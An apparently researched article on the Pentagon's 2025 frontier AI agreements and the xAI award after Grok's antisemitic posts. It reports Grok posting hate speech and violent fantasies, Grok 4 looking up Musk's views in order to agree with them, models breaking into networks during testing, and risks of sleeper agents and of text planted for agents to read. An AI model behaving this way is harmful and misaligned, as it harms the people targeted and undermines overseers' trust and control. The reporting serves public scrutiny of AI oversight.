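# The Pentagon's July 2025 frontier AI contracts and the award to xAI after Grok's "MechaHitler" posts

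## The Pentagon's frontier AI program and the terms of its four contracts

On July 14, 2025, the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four artificial intelligence companies: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Six days earlier, xAI's chatbot Grok had praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. Critics inside and outside Congress asked how the department had vetted xAI, and asked again in 2026 as the department brought Grok into military systems.

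The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which is responsible for speeding up the Pentagon's use of data, analytics and AI, awarded the contracts. By mid-2025 it was already giving staff access to commercial language models through existing platforms. Its July announcement (CDAO, 2025) listed an Army workspace, powered by Ask Sage, for the combatant commands, the Joint Staff and the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Other staff accessed models built into data platforms such as Advana and the Maven Smart System.

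With the new contracts, CDAO wanted the developers themselves to build things for it. It said this would give the department experience with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time, and help the companies understand what the military needs. The office had also called access to "top tier talent" from companies like OpenAI critical, according to a June report by the trade news site DefenseScoop.

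The Pentagon's earlier direct work with a big developer had gone badly. Under Project Maven, it paid Google to build software that picked out vehicles, buildings and people in drone footage. More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel. Management refused but later chose not to seek follow-on contracts, as Trope recounts in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, a legal study of how the Pentagon buys AI. OpenAI and Google have since loosened their rules. OpenAI's terms of service banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024, and in 2025 Google dropped a ban on AI for surveillance and for technologies meant to injure people, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

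In October 2024 President Joe Biden signed a national security memorandum directing military and intelligence agencies to adopt frontier AI models faster, within limits on how they could use them. When CDAO announced the four awards nine months later, under a different president, it referred to a "commercial-first approach" and did not mention the memorandum. The memorandum is therefore best read as policy background to the program.

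The Pentagon published the first award, to OpenAI, in mid-June 2025. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards mega contracts to Musk-owned company, other firms* described the July awards as adding three more companies to an effort that OpenAI had begun. A former Pentagon employee said that one of the three, xAI, was a late addition.

CDAO said that all four companies would develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps instead of giving a single answer. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) noted that the department had named no missions for the program, though it had earlier expressed interest in using AI for intelligence analysis, campaigning, logistics and data collection.

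### What kind of contract

Press accounts differ on what the Pentagon signed. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* described a shared contract vehicle under which the four firms would compete for individual orders. TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security* called OpenAI's award a one-year contract.

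The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists each July award as a "fixed amount, prototype, other transaction agreement" with its own number and a value of $200 million. The June notice for OpenAI has the same wording. Neither notice mentions competition for orders, so these look like four parallel agreements.

"Other transaction" is the legal name for a deal that falls outside the ordinary categories of federal contract and grant. Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes the prototype version as a flexible but legally binding way to fund research and development without all the rules that govern traditional contracts. Federal law (section 4022 of title 10 of the US Code) sets the steps:

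1. The department invites proposals for a prototype and picks one or more companies. In the usual case a "nontraditional" defense contractor, roughly a firm that has not recently done fully regulated defense work, must play a significant part.
2. The two sides negotiate terms, including many that regulation would otherwise fix for them.
3. The company builds the prototype and the department tries it out. The parties can amend the agreement as they go.
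4. If the prototype succeeds, and if the department chose the company competitively in the first place, the department may give that company a production contract without holding another competition.

The last step makes it valuable to be in the first group, because a company with a prototype agreement can move on to much larger sales that rivals outside the group cannot bid for.

Ordinary purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation and the Pentagon's supplement to it. Trope's study describes two consequences for suppliers. A company in a dispute with the government must generally keep working until it is resolved. Officials choosing among bidders also weigh each one's record on earlier federal contracts, which contracting officers document at least once a year. Parties to an other transaction agreement can include similar terms, but the regulation does not supply them automatically.

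CDAO also made the awards through its own contracting office, using what it called its "organic acquisition authority". It offered this as proof that military purchasing can keep pace with new technology. The notices list CDAO as the contracting activity.

HigherGov, a commercial site that republishes federal spending records, lists the agreements with OpenAI (*HQ08832590012*), Google (*HQ08832590013*), Anthropic (*HQ08832590014*) and xAI (*HQ08832590015*) as competed through a "program solicitation". All four pages give the number of bidders as "not applicable", and none links to a solicitation. The pages are evidence that CDAO classed the awards as competitive, but they don't show who else applied or how the office compared the candidates.

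The July notice lists the fourth awardee as AIQ Phase LLC, a San Francisco company, rather than xAI. The notice's other two awardees are Anthropic and Google, and OpenAI already had its agreement, so AIQ Phase must be the entity through which xAI signed. According to HigherGov's *AIQ Phase*, the company was founded in May 2024, is incorporated in Wyoming, and first registered for federal contracts on July 1, 2025, two weeks before the award. It can therefore hardly have had a record of past federal performance in its own name. The registration date also shows that xAI was preparing to take federal money about a week before Grok's posts.

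Sources differ on the length of the agreements. Anthropic announced a two-year agreement, and the law firm Goodwin (2026) describes it the same way, but the official notices give an estimated completion date of July 2026, after one year. HigherGov's pages explain part of the difference. OpenAI's agreement was originally due to end on June 15, 2026, so TechSpot's "one-year" matched the record at the time, but the department later extended it by a year. The spending records list the July agreements as running for two years.

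| Company | Entity that signed | Agreement number | Term in spending record | Money obligated (date of record) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Public Sector LLC | HQ0883-25-9-0012 | June 16, 2025 to June 15, 2027 | $1,999,999 (March 2026) |
| Google | Google Public Sector LLC | HQ0883-25-9-0013 | July 15, 2025 to July 14, 2027 | $1,999,998 (August 2025) |
| Anthropic | Anthropic PBC | HQ0883-25-9-0014 | July 15, 2025 to July 14, 2027 | $1,999,998 (August 2025) |
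| xAI | AIQ Phase LLC (by elimination) | HQ0883-25-9-0015 | July 15, 2025 to July 14, 2027 | $1,999,998 (August 2025) |

### Ceiling, floor and money committed

Under each agreement, the Pentagon can pay a company up to $200 million and must pay it at least about $2 million. Across the four agreements, the maximum is $800 million and the guaranteed minimum is about $8 million.

The floor matches what the department obligated, or legally committed, when it made the awards. It obligated $1,999,998 to each company, or $7,999,992 in all, from its 2025 research and development budget.

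Public records show little additional spending after that. HigherGov's page for OpenAI, last updated on March 31, 2026, lists a total of $1,999,999. Over nine months, the department had extended the agreement by a year and added one dollar in funding. By that date OpenAI had also signed an amendment extending its work to classified networks. The pages for the other three companies date from August 2025, so they cannot show later spending, and payments for classified work might not appear in a public database. The available records show about $8 million committed, while the $800 million is the maximum the Pentagon could spend under the four contracts.

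### What the companies said they would supply

In public, each company described its award in terms of what it already sold.

Anthropic was the most specific about how it would do the work. It said it would work with the department to find where frontier AI could help most, then build working prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data", meaning that it would train its models further on the military's own data. It also promised to help defense experts anticipate hostile uses of AI, and to exchange technical insights and performance data. Its Claude models were already running on classified networks through the software company Palantir, and it had a separate line, Claude Gov, for national security customers.

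Google offered mostly infrastructure. In *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*, Google vice president Kelly (2025) listed the company's specialized AI chips, its Agentspace product for building AI agents and access to its data centers across the continental United States. Kelly added that the company's isolated cloud system had recently been authorized at Impact Level 6, a Pentagon security rating that covers classified data.

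OpenAI said it would help the department "transform its administrative operations", including how service members and their families get health care, The Washington Times reported. GovCon Wire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work* also lists the analysis of purchasing data and "proactive cyber defense". The official notice for the same agreement mentions "warfighting and enterprise domains", but almost all of OpenAI's examples are enterprise uses.

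xAI described no military task in the part of its statement that Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) quoted. It used the day to launch Grok for Government, a product line for public agencies at every level, and spoke of faster everyday services and of unsolved problems in science. Anyone comparing the four statements in July 2025 would have learned least about what the Pentagon expected to get from xAI.

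### The contract papers

More details became public in September 2026, after The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and obtained more than 400 pages of documents on the four deals. The documents include the original agreements and later amendments, and many are heavily redacted. Legal Advocates has a page for them on its website.

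The release may not be fully reliable, because one of its documents may have been a draft. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and none of the pages it received is marked as a draft. But when it asked about a clause in an OpenAI amendment that sought models with "minimal refusal rates", OpenAI said the text was an early draft it had rejected. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation and later said it was not final, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). The dispute concerns a later amendment, and nobody has challenged the July 2025 terms, but it shows that the department could release the wrong document and confirm it as the signed version.

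The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making" anywhere in the armed forces, with uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to automated decision-making and "warfighting". All four contracts contain language about later refining models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems".

Much of what the Pentagon bought was advice. All four agreements provide for information sharing in both directions. The companies give the department access to their best language models and comment on its plans for adopting AI. They also brief officials on how their models perform, on current and likely uses, and on where they expect the technology to go. In return, the department may give them test datasets built around military tasks, briefings on operational missions and threats, and its own plans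 for AI. A company in the program can therefore learn what the department will want before the department asks the wider market for it.

Google agreed to brief the Pentagon, in classified and unclassified settings, on how adversaries use AI, and to run several seminars on "responsible AI". Engineers and policy experts from all four companies are to join tabletop exercises, in which participants discuss and role-play a simulated crisis.

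Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at the University of Cambridge who studies AI in military conflict, told The Intercept that this appeared to be the first explicit account of how closely the companies and the Pentagon work together. She also found it hard to reconcile the contracts' mention of autonomous systems with the "red lines" on autonomous weapons that Anthropic and OpenAI drew in 2026. That inference goes a little beyond the text, because "autonomous systems" covers more than weapons and the redactions make it impossible to tell what, if anything, the companies delivered in that category.

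The companies also agreed to forecast risks, including those of their own future products. According to the contracts, frontier developers know what the next models will be able to do, and the department can use this knowledge "to avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that the companies' forecasts so far offer little evidence and emphasize risks that suit the companies, such as a supposed AI arms race and speculative "existential" dangers. She also said that a company reporting on the dangers of its own product has a conflict of interest, so she wants independent assessors to do the work. She cited recent disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' networks during testing.

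The Pentagon has good reason to ask developers about unreleased models, because they see them months before any outsider does. Khlaaf's argument is strongest where a company's forecast replaces outside testing, and The Intercept's account quotes nothing from the July 2025 agreements that requires an independent test of a model before the military uses it. TechSpot reported that OpenAI would spend some of its money on testing and evaluating prototypes before deployment, but OpenAI would still be checking its own work. The Pentagon hired xAI to predict the dangers of frontier models within days of Grok making posts that xAI had not anticipated.

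The documents released so far also differ on oversight. OpenAI's February 2026 amendment has a fully redacted section headed "System Oversight", while The Intercept found no such section in the documents for xAI or Google. The documents are not fully comparable, because the OpenAI section belongs to its agreement for classified networks, and the government had not yet released the equivalent documents for the other companies.

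## Grok's antisemitic posts and the xAI award six days later

Anyone on X can tag @grok in a post, and the bot replies publicly in the thread. Its replies had embarrassed xAI twice before July 2025. In February, users discovered an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI engineer blamed an employee. In May, Grok answered questions about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. That month it also questioned whether Nazi Germany had killed six million Jews. xAI attributed the South Africa replies to an "unauthorized modification" of the bot's instructions. The company promised to publish those instructions and to stop employees from changing them without review, as Czopek recounts in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025).

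### From Musk's announcement to the award

On Friday, July 4, Musk wrote that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that users should notice a difference. Over the next few days, xAI rewrote Grok's published instructions, telling it to treat subjective views from the media as biased and not to avoid well-substantiated "politically incorrect" claims. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) dates this change to Sunday, July 6. A programmer interviewed in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (2025) put it on Monday.

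At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday, July 7, xAI separately changed the software around the bot. The worst posts followed on July 8.

Many of Grok's antisemitic posts stemmed from an X account under the name Cindy Steinberg, apparently run by a troll, that had called children who died in the Texas floods "future fascists". When a user asked Grok to identify a woman in a screenshot, it named Steinberg and added an antisemitic catchphrase about the surname. When asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with the problem, it named Hitler, and in a later reply it described rounding people up and sending them to camps as effective. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after the robotic Hitler in the video game Wolfenstein 3D. In other threads, it wrote violent rape fantasies about an X user and suggested ways to break into the user's house.

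Neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok on. But some of its Nazi references came without any prompting, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Screenshots are imperfect evidence that a post was unprompted, because a message to Grok can include invisible instructions, as the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) pointed out in *No, Grok, No*.

xAI disabled the bot at 3:13 p.m. Pacific time on July 8. That evening the Grok account announced that the company was removing the posts and would block hate speech before it appeared. On July 9 Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and xAI launched Grok 4, a new model whose release it had planned before the incident.

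Developers of leading models usually publish a safety report, called a system card, with each release. Grok 4 came without one, according to *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025). Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results.

xAI apologized in the night of July 11 to 12 and published a technical explanation. The Pentagon announced its award on July 14.

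Nobody has published the date xAI signed the contract. It more likely signed after Grok's posts, because CDAO spoke of "today's awards" on July 14 and spending records list July 15 as the start of the contract term. xAI could still have signed earlier, and its contracting entity had registered for federal work on July 1. Even if xAI signed before July 8, the Pentagon chose to announce the award after the posts.

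### How old instructions returned

A language model produces text by predicting what comes next. When someone tags @grok, software gives the model a text to continue, which includes the system prompt (standing instructions from xAI), the posts in the thread and the user's request. A company can change a bot's behavior within minutes by editing the system prompt, without retraining the model. The method is imprecise because a model does not follow instructions as a conventional program does. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that models do not "precisely understand their system prompts" and are still only predicting the next word.

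The July 7 update affected code "upstream" of the bot, meaning code that runs before the model writes its reply. According to xAI's statement, which the website *Groks instructies* reproduces, the update accidentally added eleven instructions that the company had stopped using. Several were harmless, such as replying in the language of the post and leaving out links. xAI then ran ablations, experiments in which engineers take out one part at a time to see which part causes an effect. It blamed three instructions:

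- Grok was to "tell it like it is" and not fear offending "people who are politically correct".
- Grok was to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its reply.
- Grok was to answer "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and not repeat what the post already contained.

xAI said these lines together made the bot put engagement ahead of its "core values" and reinforce any leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech. In a hostile thread, the instruction to match the tone pushed the model toward more hostility, and the instruction about political correctness weakened a restraint on it. Grok's reply then became part of the thread, so when the next user asked a follow-up question, the model continued from an antisemitic post under its own name. Before xAI published its explanation, Mowshowitz had described a similar spiral, in which a model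 that has begun to produce such text goes on to predict what a writer of such text would produce next.

The 16 hours ran from the update at about 11 p.m. to the shutdown at 3:13 p.m. the next day, and part of that time was night in California. xAI said it saw the bad replies "on the morning of July 8" and started investigating, so it left the bot running for at least three hours after it knew of the problem. It said it turned the bot off because of growing abuse by users.

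xAI's testing should have caught the problem earlier. The company said that it evaluates each new model by itself, connects it to the bot, and then tests the whole system, including against the kinds of users found on X. The July 7 update did not bring in a new model, and xAI did not say whether it had run any of these tests on the update. Afterwards it deleted the old instructions, tested the bot on simulations of the threads that had set it off, and added monitoring and pre-release checks.

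The safeguards promised in May also had a gap. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, searched the history of Grok's published prompts for the "tell it like it is" line and did not find it. The line reached the model by another route, so outsiders reading those prompts would have had no warning. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2025), members of Congress later asked what checks xAI had actually put in place after May.

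xAI did not blame the "politically incorrect" line that it had openly added days earlier. It removed that line on July 8, but a version of it soon returned. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* found it in the revised prompt, now with a requirement that such claims rest on empirical evidence.

### Whether the model was to blame

xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". Its head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, went further in an August letter to lawmakers that Jewish Insider obtained. Lim called the episode "a bug, plain and simple" and wrote that it had involved no change to the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning.

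The timing supports this account, since the worst posts came within hours of the update. So do reports, collected by Mowshowitz, that Grok behaved normally on the same day when people used it through a private tab. If a retrained model had been the only cause, the private version should have shown signs of the same behavior, provided that both versions ran on the same model.

There is also independent evidence that xAI's prompts could substantially change Grok's answers. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes tests in which the Times asked Grok political questions under successive versions of its instructions. By July 11, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination, so its training limited how far prompts could shift its answers.

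Mowshowitz doubted that a prompt could fully explain Grok's posts, and he suspected fine-tuning. He argued that adding the "politically incorrect" line to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would have caused nothing similar. He wrote this before xAI disclosed the other instructions, so his argument does not apply directly to the full set. Even so, it points to a gap in xAI's explanation, which does not account for why a few lines about tone and candor had such an extreme effect on this model.

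Musk had earlier blamed "a system prompt regression", according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was 'manipulated' into praising Hitler*. On July 12, the day xAI apologized, he wrote that it was surprisingly hard to avoid both a "woke" Grok and "mechahitler". He said he had spent several hours on the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". In the same post, which Maginative (2025) reproduces, he promised that the next foundation model, the large model underlying the chatbot, would be much better.

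Musk was discussing the general difficulty of steering Grok's politics, and did not deny that old code had set off the July 8 posts. Both accounts can be true if the code triggered the posts and the training supplied the material. Hall made the same point about training on unfiltered internet text. xAI's claim therefore credibly explains what changed on July 7, but it does not show that the model was sound. Outsiders could not check much further because xAI had published little about Grok's training data.

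On the afternoon of July 14, the day of the award, Grok still appeared to be calling itself "MechaHitler", according to Task & Purpose's *The Pentagon is throwing $200 million at 'Grok for Government'*. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reported that users who asked Grok 4 for its surname, with no other text, consistently got the answer "Hitler". Grok 4's use of the name had a different cause from the earlier posts.

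xAI explained this on July 15, in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced. Grok 4 has no surname, so when a user asked for one it searched the internet, and its searches picked up a viral meme about "MechaHitler". The July 8 posts had made news around the world, and the new model took that material as information about itself. xAI added an instruction that Grok should not trust outside sources about its own identity, and soon had to strengthen the wording.

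The same post described a second fault. When asked for its opinion, Grok 4 sometimes looked up what Musk or xAI had said on the subject so that it could agree with them. xAI changed the prompt to address this fault too, but treated the change as a stopgap. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported that xAI's developers wrote in a comment in the July 13 version of the prompt that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works".

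### The launch of Grok for Government

On July 14 xAI also launched Grok for Government, which it later renamed xAI for Government. The product line included Grok 4 with Deep Search and Tool Use, which let the model do research and operate other software. xAI (2025) also offered government customers custom models for national security and scientific work, applications for fields such as health care, and help from engineers with security clearances, none of which it sold to the public.

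xAI said its models would be "soon available in classified and other restricted environments", but it did not specify a date, a network or a level of security approval. It also mentioned building versions for "specific mission sets" without naming any missions.

The company announced at the same time that agencies could buy its products through the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing programs for the whole federal government. A place on GSA's schedule, a catalog of approved suppliers and terms, makes a product easier for agencies to buy but does not oblige them to. GSA was interested in Grok before the launch. FedScoop's *Elon Musk's Grok is now working with the US government* reported that GSA programmers had been discussing how to add Grok to a test environment, and two sources said the agency had approved it for an internal AI tool.

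GSA was then more hesitant than the Pentagon for a while. Its managers had met xAI in June and were eager to have Grok, according to Wired's reporting, summarized in The Independent's *Trump officials wanted to give Musk's xAI a huge contract*. In early August, GSA announced partnerships with other AI companies but not with xAI. Two employees told Wired they believed Grok's posts were the reason, but GSA did not confirm this. On September 25, however, GSA (2025) announced an 18-month agreement offering Grok 4 to federal agencies for $0.42 per organization.

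### What a public bot shows about a government model

A government version of Grok could have its own system prompt and a restricted group of users, and it would not need to reply to strangers' posts on X. It would therefore encounter few of the hostile threads that, by xAI's account, the public bot had imitated. xAI also said that no other service using its models was affected on July 8, and the reports about the private version of Grok are consistent with that. The posts are far from enough evidence to conclude that a Pentagon logistics assistant would start praising Hitler.

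Critics saw the failure as a warning about harder tasks. One expert asked The Intercept (2025) how anyone could trust such chatbots in health care, education or the justice system if they amplify hate in basic social media exchanges. This argument is stronger for the work the Pentagon had in mind than for more controlled tasks, because AI agents may have to read documents, search results and messages that their operators did not write. On July 8 Grok copied the tone of the posts it was reading, and days later Grok 4 gave itself a name it had found in a web search. In a military setting, an adversary could plant text for a model to find.

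The posts also bear on how xAI manages its products. Within two months of promising tighter control, the company released a routine update that brought back instructions it had abandoned. Its tests did not stop them, and it kept the bot online after noticing the damage. A separate government product could have stricter procedures, but xAI would still have to carry them out. Its launch announcement did not mention tests of the government versions or rules for approving changes to them.

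## The dispute in 2025 over how xAI was vetted

The Pentagon makes two separate decisions before military staff can use a company's AI model. It first selects the company for a contract, and later decides whether to authorize the model, a security approval required for each government network it runs on. A company can hold a contract for months before its model is authorized for any network. In the summer of 2025, critics mostly asked why the department had selected xAI, and officials mostly answered that no model would run without authorization.

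Authorization reviewers look mainly at how a system stores data, who can log in and what else it connects to. A chatbot could pass their review and still give bad advice, so a promise of later authorization did not fully address concerns about what Grok would write.

### A late addition to the program

On July 22, eight days after the award, NBC News reported the account of Glenn Parham, a technical lead at CDAO who had left in March. Parham said nobody there had discussed xAI for the program before he left, and that the company was behind the others in getting security approval. According to The Deep Dive's summary of NBC's report in *Elon Musk's xAI Wins Classified Pentagon Access*, the program had been in development since the Biden administration.

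Parham left more than three months before the award and did not know what the department did to examine xAI after that, so his account is weak evidence that nobody vetted the company. It is good evidence that xAI came late, although it is only one person's account. The registration of xAI's contracting entity on July 1 is also consistent with a late start.

The department has given only general reasons for its choice. CDAO (2025) wrote that frontier AI companies build the most advanced models and "pioneer efforts to address both the potential benefits and risks" of the technology. Grok 4 was by most accounts an advanced model, but xAI had released it without a safety report five days before the announcement, so the remark about risks fits xAI poorly.

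### What the department said in its defense

The department told NBC that other frontier models had also produced questionable outputs during development, and that these risks did not justify excluding xAI from prototype work. It added that each model would need authorization for the network it was to run on.

So the department did not claim to be unaware of Grok's posts, and it did not regard them as disqualifying. In its reply, it did not say whether anyone had considered them before July 14 or only after reporters contacted it.

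DefenseScoop asked CDAO what it had done before the awards to establish that the models could be trusted for military uses. An unnamed defense official replied by email that the department "will assess both the opportunities and risks" as part of prototyping, and that it was following "risk management practices throughout the technology lifecycle". The official would not say more when the reporter followed up, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead with new*. Responsible Statecraft's *Grok's latest gig* reported a refusal to "further elaborate on mission-specific use cases" in response to a request for an example of what the companies might do in the "warfighting domain".

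The official was asked about tests before the award, but the email used the future tense and described tests after it. This suggests, though it doesn't prove, that the department had done little testing of its own by then.

There is a reasonable case for working in that order, because a prototype agreement is meant to find out whether something works, and the department had guaranteed each company only about $2 million. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was the first head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (later merged into CDAO), told DefenseScoop that he was "all for" letting staff experiment with the models. But before anyone relied on them in operations, he wanted to see the companies' internal test results and tests by the government. He called the official's vague answer a missed opportunity and thought the official should have promised to work with the four companies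 on testing.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute accepted that some experimental contracts need no prior testing, but she did not think this applied to this program, which the department had announced as a way to address "critical national security challenges". She said that proper risk assessments take much longer than the department had spent on these contracts, and noted that it had recently cut its Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in half.

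Khlaaf also disputed that experiments are harmless. If a company trains a model further on military data, someone without clearance may be able to recover parts of the data just by studying the model's answers. This objection applies to all four companies, but most directly to Anthropic, which had publicly offered to fine-tune models on the department's data.

### The objections to xAI and the replies to them

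Some critics doubted that the military could rely on Grok's output. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the award in September. According to *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (2025), a release from her office, Grok had given wrong names, dates and details when asked about historical events and natural disasters. Warren conceded that all generative AI makes such mistakes, but she thought Grok was different because Musk had invited X users to help train it and they had responded with conspiracy theories and disinformation.

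Warren also quoted a claim that Grok "will happily give you advice on how to commit murders and terrorist attacks". In a later letter, Warren (2026) attributed the quote to a February 2025 Vox article. The article appeared more than four months before Grok 4, so the quote describes an older model than the one xAI was offering the government.

Shanahan pointed out that officers might use frontier models for intelligence analysis and operational plans, where an invented fact could do serious harm. Khlaaf raised a similar concern about office work, since small errors in routine documents can accumulate and affect military decisions.

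The department replied that other models go wrong too. This is a fair answer to complaints about errors in general, but it doesn't address whether Grok went wrong more often or more seriously than the other three companies' models. Settling that would require comparing the models on the same tasks, and the department has not published such a comparison.

Another objection concerned the owner's power to change the model. Khlaaf cited the July posts as proof that a developer, or an adversary, can push a model toward a chosen view, which "gives them far too much control over our military systems". She assumed that xAI had steered Grok on purpose, whereas xAI blamed an accidental update. Either way, a few lines of instructions had changed the bot's behavior within hours, and Musk had written publicly about spending hours on its system prompt.

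TechBriefly (2025) reported that Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, thought it "highly unlikely" that the tools would be used where their internal configuration could threaten national security. His view is more plausible for a network cut off from the internet, where xAI could not rewrite Grok's instructions overnight as it does on X. Someone would have to bring in the new version, and the department could insist on approving it first.

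That would not catch a change made before delivery. Khlaaf mentioned "sleeper agents", models with hidden behavior that appears only in response to a particular trigger. To look for such behavior, the government would want a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. Shanahan said it would be "a big deal" if the companies had handed theirs over. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share its weights, and OpenAI, Google and xAI did not respond. The department therefore had to trust Anthropic's control of its model too. xAI was unusual in having an owner who openly adjusted his chatbot's politics.

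The conflict-of-interest argument was that Musk ran the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, in early 2025 while owning a company that wanted government customers. In *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*, Mathews (2025) contrasted his work there with xAI's new contract. Federal law bars officials from taking part in government matters that affect their own finances. Reuters had raised the issue before the award. In *US senator calls for AI competition in Pentagon contracting*, Taylor and Ulmer recalled in May that DOGE was expanding its use of Grok to analyze government data, potentially in breach of those rules.

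Warren was concerned about both influence and data. Musk had been able to see sensitive contracting, national security and personnel records while in government. She saw no sign that the xAI contract limited what he could do with information about national security or his competitors. She also feared that xAI would train its models on service members' personal data. Few people outside the department and the company could have read the contract then, so her seeing no sign of limits was weak evidence that there were none. The papers that The Intercept later obtained show that the department could give all four companies sensitive briefings and plans.

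Musk was a White House adviser until he left the government in May. No public document shows whether the Pentagon first considered xAI before or after he left, so the timing does not settle whether he played a part. xAI's contract had the same ceiling as those of three companies whose owners held no such position, which is evidence against special generosity but does not explain how xAI was chosen. Nobody has produced evidence that Musk intervened, and the administration has never publicly addressed the overlap between his government role and his ownership of xAI, according to The Deep Dive.

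The last objection was that xAI, then two years old, had too thin a record. NBC wrote that the company lacked the kind of reputation or track record that usually leads to lucrative government contracts. Its safety work also compared badly with its rivals'. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed new safeguards because their models seemed to be nearing the point where they could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. xAI had mentioned nothing similar, according to reporting by The Verge summarized in DefenseScoop's *Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon's 'uniquely troubling' deal with Musk-owned xAI*.

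Missing safety reports are a better reason to refuse a prototype agreement than a short track record. A buyer that has not yet run its own tests depends on the seller's, and xAI had published less for the department to examine. A short record is a poor reason because Congress designed these agreements partly to attract companies that had never sold to the military.

Having four suppliers lets the department compare models on the same task and drop one that fails. Warren had made a similar argument in May, when she urged Hegseth to avoid consolidation that could lead to "higher prices, concentration of risk, and the stifling of innovation", and she repeated the warning in her September letter against the xAI award. Including xAI is consistent with that argument if the company won its place fairly, but she questioned whether it had.

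### What Congress asked

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, raised the award on the Senate floor the day after the announcement. He called it "not just wrong" and "not just offensive" but dangerous, and said the administration must explain how it had happened and what the deal covered, according to the Congressional Record's *Department of Defense and Grok AI* (2025). He overstated the case when he said the department would soon be using "the same AI model" that had called itself "MechaHitler", because xAI was offering the government Grok 4, which it released the day after those posts. He also overstated the contract's scope when he said it was to deploy Grok in defense systems. It was an agreement to build prototypes.

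On July 18, ten House Democrats led by Laura Friedman of California sent Hegseth a more precise letter. Jewish Insider's *Jewish Democrats press Pentagon about Grok contract after antisemitic meltdown* (2025) named the signers, among them Jamie Raskin, Josh Gottheimer and Debbie Wasserman Schultz. They asked about three matters:

- Could Musk alter the government version of Grok on his own, or see classified material through it? The members wanted to know whether xAI had ruled this out and whether the department had verified it independently.
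- Which technical, procedural and contractual safeguards would stop unauthorized changes, and did changes need the department's approval?
- Had the department independently audited Grok since July 8, and could it confirm that xAI had fixed the root causes?

These questions addressed the weakness in the department's defense, which was that a promise of authorization does little to establish who may change a model afterwards. The last request was for confirmation that the faults would "never reappear" in military uses, which no engineer could honestly have given for any language model.

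The members also linked the contract to what they called a pattern of tolerance for antisemitism at the Pentagon, citing Hegseth's defense of his press secretary, Kingsley Wilson, against accusations of antisemitism. This criticism concerned the department's leaders rather than CDAO's assessment of the model. The letter set no deadline for a reply.

Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on September 10, asking for answers by September 24. She asked whether officials had ever discussed the contract with Musk while he worked for the government, and whether it had gone through a "DOGE review". She also asked for xAI's full scope of work and how its contract differed from the other three, according to *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags*, a Verge report excerpted by her office. Other questions were about how the department planned to use Grok and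 who would be accountable for any failures. Warren warned that Grok "could harm DoD's strategic decision-making", in a passage quoted by MeriTalk. She called xAI's contract "uniquely troubling", and her press secretary told DefenseScoop that she had not written to Hegseth about the other three companies' contracts.

Warren's release made the evidence sound broader than it was by presenting one NBC report as, in effect, two independent sources. It quoted "a former Pentagon contracting official" as saying that the xAI contract "came out of nowhere". This was Parham, whose job had been technical. A contracting official would be expected to know how the department ran the competition, while a technical lead might know only which companies his colleagues were talking to. The release also credited "analysts" with the judgment about xAI's reputation and track record, but that sentence was NBC's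 own. When Warren used it again in March 2026, her footnote cited NBC's article.

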